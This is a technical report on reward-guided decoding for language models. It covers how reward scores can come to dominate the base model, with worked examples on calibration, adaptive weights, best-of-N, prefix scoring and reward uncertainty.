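# Keeping reward guidance from dominating the base model during decoding: calibration, adaptive weights and reward uncertainty

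## How a reward model steers decoding and how it comes to dominate

Reward-guided decoding methods steer a language model while it writes, without retraining it. A second model, the reward model, scores candidate pieces of text, and the decoding procedure favours those that score well. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the standard way of fitting a language model to people's preferences, uses the same kind of score to change the model's weights. *ARGS* (Khanov, Burapacheep and Li, 2024) describes that training as unstable and expensive, and a developer has to repeat it whenever the reward model changes. Guidance at decoding time avoids the retraining but needs extra computation for every response. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (Yang, Xerri and colleagues, 2026) describes the same trade-off for all methods that adjust a model's next-token probabilities.

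The base model is the frozen language model, which many papers call the reference model or reference policy. The proxy reward is the score the decoder can compute, and the true reward is the quality that score stands for. When the score has too much influence on which words are chosen, the text earns a high proxy reward but becomes repetitive, off-topic and, in bad cases, ungrammatical. Reward hacking, or over-optimisation, occurs when the true reward falls while the proxy reward keeps rising.

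### Logits and preference pairs

A language model generates text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each step, the network computes one number, a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. Greedy decoding takes the most probable token, while sampling draws one at random according to the probabilities. The probability of a response is the product of its token probabilities, so its logarithm is the sum of the tokens' log probabilities.

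A reward model is usually a language model too, with a small output layer (a reward head) that returns a single number in place of the logits. Its training data are pairs. An annotator sees two responses to the same prompt and marks the better one, and training raises the probability that the reward model assigns to the annotator's choice:

P(a preferred to b) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(a) − r(b))))

The formula depends only on the difference r(a) − r(b), so adding five to the reward of every response to a prompt changes nothing, and the zero point is arbitrary. The spread of the rewards is also partly arbitrary. If the annotators' labels never contradict one another, a reward model that already orders every pair correctly can always improve its fit by widening all the gaps. How far it widens them depends on how long it was trained and how strongly the developer regularized it. A reward of 3 from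 one reward model therefore need not mean the same as a reward of 3 from another. The ordering is unreliable too. The reward model that Khanov and colleagues trained agreed with the human label on only 74.58% of validation pairs.

### The reward-tilted distribution

How should a decoder weigh such a score against the base model's own judgement of what text is likely? The usual answer starts from an objective with two terms. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy*, present it as the common core of RLHF, controlled decoding and several other methods. For a fixed prompt, let π₀(y) be the probability that the base model gives to response y. The aim is to find the distribution π that maximises

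average reward under π − β × KL(π‖π₀)

The second term is the KL divergence, the average of log(π(y)/π₀(y)) over outputs y drawn from π. It is zero when π equals the base model π₀ and grows as π moves away from it. The constant β sets how strongly the objective penalizes this divergence.

The solution takes a few lines. Both terms are averages under π, so they combine into one:

−β × average under π of log[ π(y) / (π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β)) ]

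Let Z be the sum of π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) over all possible responses, and define

π\*(y) = π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

The objective then equals β log Z − β KL(π‖π\*). The first term does not depend on π, and the KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when π = π\*, so π\* maximizes the objective. This reward-tilted distribution is the base model's distribution with each response reweighted by the exponential of its scaled reward.

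The guidance strength is w = 1/β. Under the tilt, one extra unit of reward multiplies a response's odds against the other responses by e^w, which is 2.7 at w = 1 and about 22,000 at w = 10. A modest-looking increase in w can therefore make the choice of response depend almost entirely on the reward model.

Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024) give a small demonstration in *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models*. They derived the reward from the difference between a model before and after preference training, rather than from a separate reward model, and varied how strongly it steered decoding. Their prompt asked how to make a fake credit card. At strength 0, the model listed the steps. At one sixth, it disclaimed criminal activity but still offered a general overview, and at 1 it warned that this was a crime. At 10, it still gave the warning, but words ran together and capitals appeared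 in the wrong places.

Nobody can sample from π\* directly, because Z is a sum over every response the model could write. Practical methods use a computable substitute.

### The token rule

The most direct substitute applies the tilt one token at a time. Khanov and colleagues introduced it in this form as ARGS, short for alignment as reward-guided search. At each step the decoder takes the k tokens that the base model rates most probable, appends each in turn to the text so far, asks the reward model to score the result, and computes

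score = log-probability + w × reward

The greedy version picks the token with the highest score, while a stochastic version samples from the softmax of the scores. In *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) give the resulting distribution, in which each token's probability is proportional to its probability under the base model times exp(w × reward). Khanov and colleagues write the first term of the score as the language model's output. Logits and log-probabilities differ by the same constant for every token at a given step, so either gives the same choice.

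This resembles sampling from the tilted distribution π\* but is not quite the same. To sample exactly from π\*, the decoder would have to multiply each token's probability by the average of exp(w × reward) over all the finished responses that might follow that token. Chittepu and colleagues point out that this average is intractable and that token-level methods do not match it. These methods use the score of the unfinished text instead, which a reward model trained on finished responses can misjudge. *Controlling Multimodal LLMs via Reward-guided Decoding* (2025) notes that text cut off in the middle of a word can score below a worse candidate that ends cleanly.

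The rule also requires k reward evaluations per token. With k = 10 and a base model of 2.7 billion parameters, Khanov and colleagues found that generation took 1.9 times as long as greedy decoding. The survey *Sailing by the Stars* (2025) lists this extra computation as the main weakness of token-level guidance. It also describes step-level guidance, which scores whole segments or reasoning steps and so calls the reward model less often.

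*SyRuP* (2026), a method for making models follow their system prompts more closely, still uses this rule. It adds a weighted, learned token-level reward to the base model's logits, along with a second weighted term that measures how much the system prompt shifts the base model's own predictions. It considers only the base model's top k tokens, specifically to keep the reward from overriding fluency.

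### Best-of-N and soft best-of-N

Best-of-N draws N independent whole responses from the base model, scores each with the reward model, and returns the one with the highest score. N, rather than w, sets how strongly the reward model influences the output. At N = 1 the output is an ordinary sample from the base model, and as N grows it moves towards the responses the reward model scores highest.

A short calculation shows how far it moves. Replace each response's reward by its rank u, the fraction of the base model's responses that score no higher. If the base model spreads its probability thinly over a great many responses, the ranks of its samples are evenly distributed between 0 and 1, and the highest of N such ranks has density N·u^(N−1). The KL divergence is the average logarithm of that density, which is log N plus (N − 1) times the average of log u. That last average is −1/N. Hence

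KL = log N − (N − 1)/N

which comes to about 1.4 at N = 10, 3.6 at N = 100 and 5.9 at N = 1,000 (in natural logarithms). A tenfold increase in samples adds a little over 2 each time, so N is a gentle dial.

Beirami and colleagues proved that this formula, which papers had quoted as exact for years, is an upper bound. The bound can be loose. Suppose the base model has two equally likely answers, one good and one bad. Best-of-N returns the good answer with probability 1 − 1/2^N, so the true divergence never exceeds log 2, about 0.69, while the formula grows without limit as N increases. The gap between the formula and the true divergence is at most 2N(N − 1)δ, where δ is the probability of the base model's most likely response. With N = 100 and no response likelier than one in a million, the gap is under 0.02. The formula is therefore nearly exact for long free-form answers but far too high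 for yes-or-no answers.

Best-of-N has two properties that the token rule lacks. It uses only the order of the scores, so multiplying every reward by ten does not change its choice. It also cannot make any response more than N times as likely as it is under the base model, because the decoder can only choose a response that appears among the N samples.

Soft best-of-N draws the same N samples but picks one at random, with probability proportional to exp(r/λ). *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) introduces λ as a temperature. As λ approaches zero, the method becomes ordinary best-of-N, and as λ grows, it approaches the base model. For any fixed λ, the output converges to the reward-tilted distribution with w = 1/λ as N increases, and the KL divergence between the two shrinks in proportion to 1/N. For rewards between 0 and 1, the divergence is at most sinh²(1/(2λ))/N. With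 100 samples, this bound is 0.014 at w = 2 but 55 at w = 10, so guaranteeing a close match at strong tilts takes an impractical number of samples.

### Two tokens

The arithmetic of domination fits into a single decoding step. Suppose the base model gives token A a probability of 0.60 and token B a probability of 0.05, and the reward model scores them 0.2 and 1.0. Leave the other tokens aside. The base model favours A by a factor of 12, or ln 12 ≈ 2.48 on the logarithmic scale. The reward favours B by 0.8 for each unit of w. B overtakes A when

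w = ln 12 / 0.8 ≈ 3.1

The greedy token rule always picks A below that value and B above it. With sampling, the change is gradual. B is about a fifth as likely as A at w = 1, between four and five times as likely at w = 5, and about 250 times as likely at w = 10.

Restricting the choice to the top k tokens would not have stopped this. After A and B, only 0.35 of the probability remains, so at most seven other tokens can be as likely as B, and B is sure to be among the ten candidates that Khanov and colleagues score. The filter removes absurd tokens but keeps unlikely ones like B. Even if no single swap looked extreme, ten of them, each to a token 12 times less likely, would make the response 12¹⁰, or about sixty billion, times less probable under the base model than the text it replaced.

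### What happened when ARGS turned up the weight

Khanov and colleagues ran an early sweep of w with a base model of LLaMA-7B fine-tuned on the preferred responses of a public dataset of helpful and harmless dialogue. They measured average reward, diversity (how rarely word sequences repeat) and coherence (how close the response is to the prompt in a sentence-embedding space). Average reward rose with w up to a point and then declined. Coherence held up at w = 0.5 and w = 1 but dropped when w became too large. Diversity was generally higher than with greedy decoding.

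With w = 1.5, the value that did best on validation prompts, guided decoding had an average reward of 6.87, compared with 5.73 for greedy decoding. Diversity rose from 0.619 to 0.670, while coherence fell from 0.544 to 0.526. GPT-4 judged the guided response at least as good as the greedy one on 64.33% of 300 prompts. On the same LLaMA model without fine-tuning, reward, diversity and coherence all improved.

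The same model that guided the decoding also computed these rewards, which limits what we can conclude from the gains. It also makes the decline at high w surprising, because reward hacking would raise the proxy reward while quality fell, and here the proxy reward itself fell. Khanov and colleagues suspect that a large w favours short-term reward. A decoder that picks the best-scoring next token at every step can produce text from which no high-scoring response is reachable, so it can fail to maximise even the reward model's own score.

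Some of the damage also does not show in the averages. In one sample output at w = 1.5, the guided model answers a question about winter gloves by recommending leather, then writes seven sentences in a row that begin "They are also". This may still be better than the unguided model's answer, which was that it did not understand the question. But the repetition appeared even though 1.5 was the tuned weight rather than an excessive one.

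### Mismatched scales

If both rewards in the two-token example are multiplied by ten, the gap between them becomes 8, and B now overtakes A at w ≈ 0.31. Multiplying w by ten instead would have the same effect, because the reward affects the score only through its product with w. A weight that works with one reward model may therefore be far too large for another whose scores spread more widely, and preference training does not prevent such differences in spread. Khanov and colleagues used w = 1.5 for their LLaMA models and w = 2 for their OPT models, though the data also differed.

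Score calibration fixes this by mapping reward scores to quantities with a fixed meaning, such as a rank among the base model's own responses or a probability that the answer is right. A unit of reward, and therefore a given value of w, then means the same thing across prompts and reward models. This report uses "tuning" for choosing w itself on held-out data, although papers often call that calibration too. Chittepu and colleagues, for instance, "calibrate" the multiplier that sets how much a harmfulness score counts against a helpfulness score. If score calibration preserves the order of the responses to a prompt, best-of-N still returns the same response, even if the reward model overrated it.

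### The winner's curse

Overrated responses cause a separate problem because selection favors them. Suppose the proxy reward of each response is its true reward plus an independent error, both normally distributed with standard deviation 1. The highest proxy reward among 100 responses averages about 3.5 above the mean, and on average half of that excess is error. Even though no individual score is biased, the winning response is selected partly because its error is large and positive, and this error grows on average with the number of candidates. Auction theorists call this the winner's curse, after bidders who win because they overestimated the value of what was for sale.

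In this simple case, more selection still increases true reward, but only half as much as it appears to. True reward falls when the errors are worse than this, for example when they grow as text becomes out-of-distribution, meaning unlike anything in the reward model's training data. Strong guidance pushes text in that direction. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) derives conditions under which the fall is inevitable. The best-known measurements come from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), which used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human judges and trained smaller proxy models on its labels. As best-of-N or reinforcement learning moved the output further from the base model, the proxy score kept rising, roughly in line with the square root of the KL divergence, while the gold score rose at first and then fell.

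How far it is safe to go depends on how much the reward model has learned. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, analyse an idealised decoder that selects among responses whose true rewards are independent normal variables with standard deviation σ, knowing only the results of M pairwise comparisons. If the decoder stays within a KL divergence of K from a base model that is blind to reward, its average gain in true reward is at most

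σ √(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where p is the share of responses that suit a given prompt. The K in the bound says that a small move can buy only a small gain. The logarithm comes from the data: M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, and about all the others the decoder knows nothing. Once K passes roughly log(pM), further guidance buys no more true reward, however high the proxy climbs. For best-of-N, where K is close to log N − 1, this implies that the useful number of samples grows about in proportion to the number of comparisons, while the gain itself creeps up only as the square root of a logarithm.

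Aouad and colleagues tested the formula with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. It accounted for 97 to 99% of the variation for both best-of-N and tilting. However, the gold model is not a human judge, and the bound alone describes a plateau but does not predict the fall. Still, it implies that rescaling cannot fix the problem, because past a certain guidance strength the decoder is choosing on information that the reward model does not have.

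The matching remedy is to estimate reward uncertainty, meaning how wrong a given score may be, and to decode on a pessimistic score, the reward minus some multiple of its uncertainty. In the two-token example, suppose A's reward has an uncertainty of 0.1 and B's has 0.9, perhaps because the reward model saw little text like B in training. Subtracting half of each uncertainty lowers A's score to 0.15 and B's to 0.55. The gap shrinks from 0.8 to 0.4, and B overtakes A only at w ≈ 6.2 instead of 3.1. The gap shrinks only because the two uncertainties differ; if both were 0.5, B would still overtake A at 3.1. An uncertainty estimate therefore helps only if it is larger where the reward model is more wrong, which is a demanding requirement.

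### One weight for unequal needs

Even if rewards were perfectly scaled and accurate, a fixed weight w could be too small at some steps and too large at others. Suppose the base model gives probability 0.98 to a harmful opening and 0.001 to a refusal, and the reward gap is again 0.8. The refusal wins only when w exceeds ln 980 / 0.8, about 8.6. A decoder with w fixed at 9 would choose the refusal, but it would also choose B over A at every ordinary step like the one above, where the base model's preference was probably sound and little was at stake. With w fixed at 3, it would keep A at those steps but also choose the harmful opening.

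The same conflict appears between whole tasks. *Entropy Aware Reward Guidance for Diffusion Language Model Alignment* (2026) studies diffusion language models, which refine many positions of a text in parallel. Guidance that is too strong can make these models output nothing but dashes. The number of guidance steps sets the guidance strength. Raising it from one to five increased the reward but led to reward hacking after a certain point, and the best number varied by dataset. The main experiments still used three steps throughout. Most practitioners similarly choose one setting that works tolerably on average and keep it.

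The remedy here is adaptive weighting, in which the decoder computes the reward weight w separately for each token, prompt or reward. It uses a signal available at that moment, such as how evenly the base model spreads its probability. Errors in that signal lead to errors in the weight. If the signal comes from the reward model's own scores, overconfident scores will increase the weight given to the reward model.

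Each of these causes makes B appear where A belonged, so the output alone doesn't show which one is responsible. Lowering w and measuring again partly distinguishes them. If a smaller w restores the text on every prompt and keeps the benefit, the scales were mismatched. If the best w differs from prompt to prompt, the problem was using a single weight for all of them. If the highest-scoring responses are still among the worst to read at any w that has an effect, the errors are in the reward model, and no choice of weight will remove them.

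## Putting reward scores on a scale the decoder can use

Preference training depends only on the difference between the rewards of two responses to the same prompt, so it never compares scores across prompts. If all the scores for one prompt are higher than those for another, that offset doesn't affect the decoder's choices, because the decoder also compares candidates for a single prompt.

Differences in the spread of reward scores change the decoder's choices. In principle the labels determine the spread. If annotators prefer one response to another 88% of the time, the best-fitting gap between the scores is 2. But preference datasets often have only one label per pair, so the size of a gap depends on how the network generalises from other pairs. The network can widen the gaps on some kinds of prompt and narrow them on others without changing the order of the responses.

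Suppose the rewards for the base model's answers to a cooking question are normally distributed with standard deviation 0.5, and the rewards for its poems are normally distributed with standard deviation 3. Tilting a normal distribution with standard deviation s by exp(w × reward) raises the mean reward by ws² and gives a KL divergence of w²s²/2 from the original distribution. With w = 1, the divergence is 0.125 for the cooking question, less than that of best-of-2, and 4.5 for the poem, about the same as that of best-of-245. A developer who tunes w on a mixture of such prompts gets a compromise value that hardly steers the cooking answers and may wreck the poems.

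### Ranks among the base model's own responses

Balashankar, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *InfAlign*, remove the spread altogether. They replace the score of a response y to a prompt x by its calibrated reward:

C(x, y) = average over z of [ 1 if r(x, y) > r(x, z), ½ if the two are equal, 0 otherwise ]

Here z is a response that the base model writes to the same prompt. C is the probability that y outscores a fresh attempt by the base model, with ties counting half. Since nobody can average over every possible z, they estimate it from a sample:

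1. Draw K responses to the prompt from the base model. Balashankar and colleagues use K = 100.
2. Score them all with the reward model and sort the scores.
3. For any response that needs a calibrated reward, count how many of the K it outscores, add half the number it ties with, and divide by K.

A response that beats 93 of the 100 gets a score of 0.93, whether it beats them by 0.2 points or by 20. Applying any strictly increasing function to the rewards, such as multiplying them all by ten, doesn't change this score.

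This gives w a fixed meaning. As long as the base model spreads its probability thinly, the ranks are evenly distributed on every prompt and for every reward model, so the effect of tilting by exp(w × rank) depends only on w. At w = 10, the average rank of the output rises from 0.5 to 0.90 for both the cooking question and the poem, with a KL divergence of 1.3. Best-of-10 does almost the same, with an average rank of 0.91 and a divergence of 1.4, because best-of-N also depends only on ranks. It gives the rank u of its output the density N·u^(N−1), which is exactly what a tilt with log u as the reward and w = N − 1 would produce.

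The estimate from 100 samples is rough. The error bound that Balashankar and colleagues give implies that, with 95% probability, every estimated rank for a prompt is within 0.14 of the true one. Narrowing that to 0.01 would take more than 18,000 samples. The estimate also can't distinguish among responses better than the best of the 100, because they all get a rank of exactly 1. Even a decoder with a strong tilt therefore cannot favor a one-in-a-thousand response over a one-in-two-hundred response if both beat the whole sample.

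Balashankar and colleagues checked how close a real reward model comes to this scale. They took 10 random prompts from the test split of Anthropic's helpfulness dataset, drew 100 base-model responses to each, and plotted score against rank. If the reward model were perfectly calibrated, the points for every prompt would lie on the diagonal. For most prompts they lay well off it, by an amount that varied with the prompt. The test covers only ten prompts and one reward model, and it gives no summary number. The diagonal is also a narrow standard, because a reward model can order every response correctly and still miss it if its scores bunch in the middle. For decoding, the variation between prompts matters more than the distance from the diagonal, because a single correction could remove a distortion that all prompts shared.

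### From training to decoding

InfAlign, a training method from Balashankar and colleagues, passes the ranks through a function chosen to suit how people will sample from the finished model, then fine-tunes the model on the result with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. With plain ranks as the reward, the trained model achieved a better trade-off between win rate and KL divergence than rival methods on helpfulness and harmlessness, and matched them on summarisation. With an exponential function of the rank, its win rate under best-of-4 sampling beat the strongest rival by up to 3% on helpfulness and 8% on summarisation. The judge was a larger reward model that agreed with human labels on about 77% of pairs. These results are all for fine-tuned models, so they don't measure how ranks would work with a frozen model.

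The formula carries over, since it needs only a base model, a reward model and a sample. It is easy to apply in soft best-of-N because the N responses already exist, so the decoder can replace each reward with its rank among the N without drawing more samples. The temperature λ then means the same thing on every prompt. HedgeTune, a procedure for choosing guidance strength, also works with ranks.

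The token rule is harder because its decoder would need 100 finished responses before writing the first token, and by then it could return the best of them. Training can spread this computation over many uses of the same prompt, but a deployed model mostly receives new prompts. Ranks among finished responses also do not apply to a half-written one, so the decoder would need a pool of unfinished texts of about the same length and meaningful scores for them.

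### Fitting scores to outcomes

A rank doesn't measure absolute quality, so the best of 100 wrong answers to a maths problem still has a rank near 1. A developer who has outcomes, such as answers marked right or wrong, can instead map scores to probabilities of success in one of two classic ways.

Platt scaling fits a logistic curve,

P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a × score + b)))

with a and b set to make the recorded outcomes as likely as possible. Two parameters need little data, but the fit is poor if the true relationship has another shape.

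Isotonic regression assumes only that the probability never falls as the score rises. The algorithm sorts the responses by score and starts with each response as its own group, with its outcome, 1 or 0, as the group's average. Wherever a group has a higher average than the next group up, the algorithm merges the two and gives them their pooled average. Six responses with the outcomes 0, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, from the lowest score to the highest, get the probabilities 0, ⅓, ⅓, ⅓, 1, 1. Isotonic regression can fit any rising curve, but it needs more data, and it gives the same probability to some responses with different raw scores.

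Both methods usually fit one curve to all prompts, which fails here because the same score can correspond to different chances of success on different prompts. Suppose a score of 2 corresponds to a 90% chance of success on easy problems and 30% on hard ones. If the data contain equal numbers of easy and hard problems at that score, the fitted curve assigns 60%, which is the correct average but too low for the easy problems and too high for the hard ones.

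For a decoder, a global curve can even be worse than no curve, because it makes the decoder depend on the overall level of the scores on each prompt. Preference training leaves that level arbitrary, and it has no effect when the decoder uses raw scores. With a = 1 and b = 0, for example, the curve turns scores of −0.5 and 0.5 on one prompt into 0.38 and 0.62, and scores of 3 and 4 on another into 0.95 and 0.98. The raw gap is 1 on both prompts, but it now has about eight times as much influence on the prompt with the lower scores.

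Fitting a separate curve for each prompt would avoid the problem, but it requires graded answers to the prompt the decoder is working on. A more practical correction takes the prompt as input, as quantile regression does for the step scores of process reward models.

### Log-odds for a bounded reward

Some reward models are trained on outcomes from the start. *Reward Guided Decoding for Generative Recommendation* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes one at Kuaishou, a Chinese video platform. The recommender generates each item as a short sequence of codes, much as a language model generates tokens. It uses beam search, which keeps the best few partial sequences at every step. A reward head on the same network outputs a probability p that the user will click, follow or send a gift. Because the head learns from recorded behaviour rather than from comparisons between pairs, its output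 has a natural zero and a natural spread.

A probability is still the wrong thing to add to a log-probability. Two probabilities never differ by more than 1, so at w = 1 the reward could never overturn a base-model preference stronger than a factor of 2.7. For rare events it would do almost nothing. Raising the chance of a gift from 0.001 to 0.01 would add just 0.009 to an item's score. Yang and colleagues therefore convert the probability to log-odds before adding it:

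score = log-probability + w × log( p / (1 − p) )

The same improvement now adds 2.3, enough to offset a tenfold preference of the base model.

Raising p from 0.9 to 0.99 also adds 2.4 to the log-odds, although the event becomes only 10% more likely. Yang and colleagues describe the sum as a Bayesian update of the base model, but by Bayes' rule, conditioning the base model on a click would add log p. This nearly matches the log-odds when clicks are rare, but it increases by only 0.1 for the same change in p. An overconfident head with outputs near 1 can therefore dominate the base model. The transform doesn't correct this overconfidence, because it only undoes the sigmoid function that turned the network's raw output into a probability.

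On three datasets of Amazon reviews, the whole system found the user's next item among its top ten up to 11.49% more often than the best competing method. Moderate guidance worked best, and when w was too large the reward dominated and accuracy fell. On Kuaishou's own data, guidance by clicks raised the click score from a separate ranking model by 3.2%, while the hit rate fell from 0.827 to 0.823. A two-week trial on live traffic gave 0.392% more clicks per page view and 0.689% more watch time. The trial is the best evidence because it measured real behaviour rather than another model's predictions. But Yang and colleagues did not run the same decoder with raw probabilities, so it is unclear how much of the gain comes from the log-odds.

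### Scores for unfinished text

All of this assumes that the score is meaningful, which may not be true for an unfinished response. The usual loss uses only the scores of finished responses. Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Critical Look at Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation*, prove that it therefore allows any score for a prefix, the part of a response written so far. Their example is a reward model that gives 0 to every prefix and the right score to every finished response. Its loss is as low as possible, but under the token rule the base model alone would choose every token except the last. If the prefix scores were random instead, the loss would be the same, but the reward model would steer the text at random.

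The theorem concerns what the training loss allows. In practice, a network will usually give similar scores to a text and to the same text without its last few words, and ARGS does benefit somewhat from such scores. But training doesn't guarantee this similarity, which is least reliable for short prefixes, where the decoder's choices affect everything that follows.

Rashid and colleagues respond by training on prefixes. They cut the preferred and the rejected response at the same length i, let each piece inherit the label of its whole, and apply the usual pairwise loss:

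loss at length i = −log σ( r(first i tokens of the preferred response) − r(first i tokens of the rejected one) )

where σ is the logistic function. Many of these labels look absurd, since two responses may both begin with "The". But a reward model always gives identical openings identical scores, so the gap for such a pair is zero from the start and the pair has no effect on training. With unlimited data and a flexible enough network, σ of the gap between two prefixes equals the probability that a response which begins with one is preferred to a response which begins with the other. Early tokens that predict little about the outcome then get small gaps and hence little influence.

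That probability refers to the responses in the preference data, which another model may have written. A prefix that usually leads to good answers in that data may lead to worse ones when the base model continues it. Controlled decoding, an earlier method, trains its prefix scores on the base model's own continuations, but developers must then repeat the training for every new base model. Even perfect prefix scores would not make the token rule sample from the reward-tilted distribution. Rashid and colleagues show that each step follows a ratio of two different tilted distributions, one for each prefix length.

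A summarisation test compared prefix training with the training used in ARGS. Both used the same greedy token rule, and a separate reward model scored the summaries. The average reward was 2.06 with prefix training and 1.57 with ARGS. Sampling tokens instead of choosing them greedily raised the prefix-training average to 2.36, compared with 2.2 for best-of-10. GPT-4 preferred the summaries from the sampling version to those from ARGS in 73% of comparisons.

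The dialogue results were much weaker. The greedy version tied with ARGS at −0.97, and sampling reached −0.88, with standard errors of about 0.19. Best-of-10 scored 0.17. In English-to-German translation, ARGS lowered the standard quality score from 31.7 to 29.4, while prefix training raised it to 33.2. This fits the theorem, but the standard errors of about 3.5 are too large to confirm the pattern. Prefix training clearly helped in one task and may have helped in the others, but best-of-N often did better where there was enough compute to run it.

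### When the base model pulls too hard

Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment*, argue that the base model can also overwhelm the reward. In their example, a base model answers a political question with a left-leaning response 90% of the time and a neutral one 10% of the time. The user values the neutral response at 2 and the left-leaning one at 1. With those values as rewards and w = 1, the tilted model still gives the left-leaning response 77% of the time. Rewards of 3 for the neutral response and 0 for the other would lower that to 31% and raise the user's average value from 1.23 to 1.69.

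With only two responses, tripling w would have the same effect, but the proposal differs when there are many responses and prompts. Wang and colleagues ask which reward between 0 and a cap B would serve the user best under the tilt. Moving probability towards a response raises the average value only if that response's value is above the current average. The best capped reward therefore gives B to every response whose value is above a threshold and 0 to every response below it, where the threshold is the average value the tilted model achieves. In the political example with B = 3, the threshold is 1.69. The cap also limits the damage, because the tilt can change the odds between two responses by a factor of at most e^(wB).

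They estimate the threshold for each prompt from ten base-model responses and replace the jump with a smooth curve, so that a small change in score doesn't flip the reward. They then compared this shaping with two simpler ways of rescaling the rewards for each prompt: stretching them to run from 0 to B between the lowest and highest of the ten samples, and subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation. With ARGS as the decoder, the average rewards were:

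| Prompts and base model | No guidance | Raw reward | Lowest to highest | Mean and standard deviation | Threshold shaping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF, Qwen3-8B | 2.76 | 3.23 | 3.24 | 3.02 | 3.33 |
| SHP, Qwen3-8B | 2.95 | 3.26 | 3.14 | 3.15 | 3.40 |
| HH-RLHF, Llama3-8B | −0.24 | 1.87 | 1.84 | 0.37 | 2.04 |
| SHP, Llama3-8B | 1.62 | 2.97 | 3.20 | 2.83 | 3.29 |

Standardising the rewards for each prompt, which is meant to correct unequal spreads, did worse than using the raw rewards in all four rows. This may be partly because Wang and colleagues tuned w for the raw reward and kept it fixed for every other method, so the standardised rewards ran at a weight chosen for a different scale. Their result is good evidence that a developer who rescales the reward must tune w again, but weaker evidence against standardising itself. Stretching the rewards between the extremes has a different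 flaw. As Wang and colleagues suggest, one outlier among the ten samples squeezes all the others together. Ranks would avoid that problem, but the comparison did not include them.

The same reward model guided the decoding and computed these averages. As a check, GPT-4 compared outputs on 300 prompts and rated threshold shaping at least as good as the raw reward in 67% of cases on average. This figure counts ties as successes, so two equally good methods would also score above 50%.

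The theory assumes the user's values are known, but the experiments use a reward model's scores instead. Shaping helps overcome the base model's resistance to these scores, which is useful when the scores are right, because the resistance is then a bias. But when the scores are wrong, that resistance keeps the text sensible, and we can't tell from the scores alone whether they are right.

### When the order is wrong

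Rescaling reward scores with ranks, logistic or isotonic curves, log-odds or thresholds never reverses the order of two responses, so if a reward model scores a padded answer above a correct one, none of these methods can put the correct answer first.

Ranks can amplify noise in the reward scores. Suppose the base model's answers to a simple question are all equally good, and their scores differ by at most 0.05, purely from noise. With raw scores and w = 1, the noise changes the odds between any two answers by at most about 5%. Ranks spread the same answers evenly from 0 to 1, so at w = 10 the odds of the top-ranked answer over the bottom-ranked one rise by a factor of about 22,000. The small gaps indicated that the choice hardly mattered, and rank calibration discards that information. It is therefore better suited to reward models whose gaps carry little information than to those with meaningful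 gaps.

One experiment by Balashankar and colleagues seems to contradict this, but its result most likely comes from the separate training they gave their calibrated reward models. They planted a false cue in the helpfulness training data by putting "Sure" at the start of preferred responses, then tested on pairs in which the rejected response began with "Sure". The calibrated reward models scored the better response higher more often than the uncalibrated ones did. Exact ranks can't explain this improvement, because accuracy on a pair depends only on which response scores higher, and exact ranks don't change that.

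## Correcting overconfident scores for unfinished reasoning

For maths problems and other tasks with a checkable answer, a score can represent the probability that an unfinished solution will reach the correct answer, which is more useful than a rank. Process reward models score a solution's intermediate steps as well as its finished answer, and developers often interpret these scores, which range from 0 to 1, as that probability.

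In best-of-N, the decoder uses these scores to pick one of N complete solutions. In beam search, it uses them earlier, on partial solutions. In each round, the base model writes M possible next steps for each of K partial solutions, and the decoder scores all K × M results and keeps the best K. *Know What You Don't Know* (Park, Greenewald and colleagues, 2025) sets both K and M to 8, so each round discards 56 of 64 candidates.

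Both procedures depend only on the order of the scores. Their values matter when they determine how many solutions the decoder draws, because scores that are too high will then stop the search too soon.

### Checking what a score of 0.6 means

If scores are probabilities, about 60% of the attempts to finish prefixes scored 0.6 should reach the correct answer. To collect data for this check, Park and colleagues used 500 problems from the training set of MATH, a collection of competition problems. They had a base model write eight solutions to each problem, cut each solution off after every step, and had the same model finish each resulting prefix eight times. If five of the eight completions are correct, the prefix's estimated success rate is 5/8. This estimate is rough, with a standard deviation of 0.17 when the true rate is 0.6.

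The success rate depends on the base model as well as on the text. A strong model may correctly finish a solution that a weak one would get wrong, but a process reward model's only input is the text, so it gives the same score in both cases. No single set of scores can therefore be right for every base model. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) tests an easier property, whether the latest step is correct, which doesn't depend on which model continues. For this property, 100 labels were enough to cut the calibration error from 0.073 to 0.011.

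These figures are expected calibration errors. Each is the average gap between the mean prediction and the mean success rate within bins of similar predictions, weighted by bin size. A perfectly calibrated model has an error of 0, but so does a model that returns the dataset's average success rate for every prefix, even though its predictions don't distinguish good prefixes from bad ones.

Park and colleagues found that off-the-shelf process reward models mostly gave scores that were too high, especially when the base model was weak or the problems were hard. *Mitigating Premature Exploitation in Particle-based Monte Carlo for Inference-Time Scaling* (2025) reports the same overconfidence in two process reward models on MATH500, a 500-problem test set, with the weaker reward model more overconfident. When a search repeatedly copies high-scoring partial solutions and drops the rest, this overconfidence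 causes it to commit early to a few of them.

### From a success rate to a number of samples

Suppose each completion has an independent chance p of being correct. The chance that n completions all fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. To have at least one correct completion with probability C, the decoder needs

n ≥ log(1 − C) / log(1 − p)

rounded up to a whole number. Park and colleagues call the use of this rule instance-adaptive scaling, because it gives easy problems few samples and hard problems many.

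If the target is 95% and each sample has a true chance of 0.3 of being correct, the formula gives 8.4, so the decoder should draw 9 samples. If an overconfident reward model estimates that chance as 0.6, the formula gives 3.3 and the decoder draws only 4. The probability that at least one sample is correct is then 1 − 0.7⁴, or 76%, compared with 96% for 9 samples.

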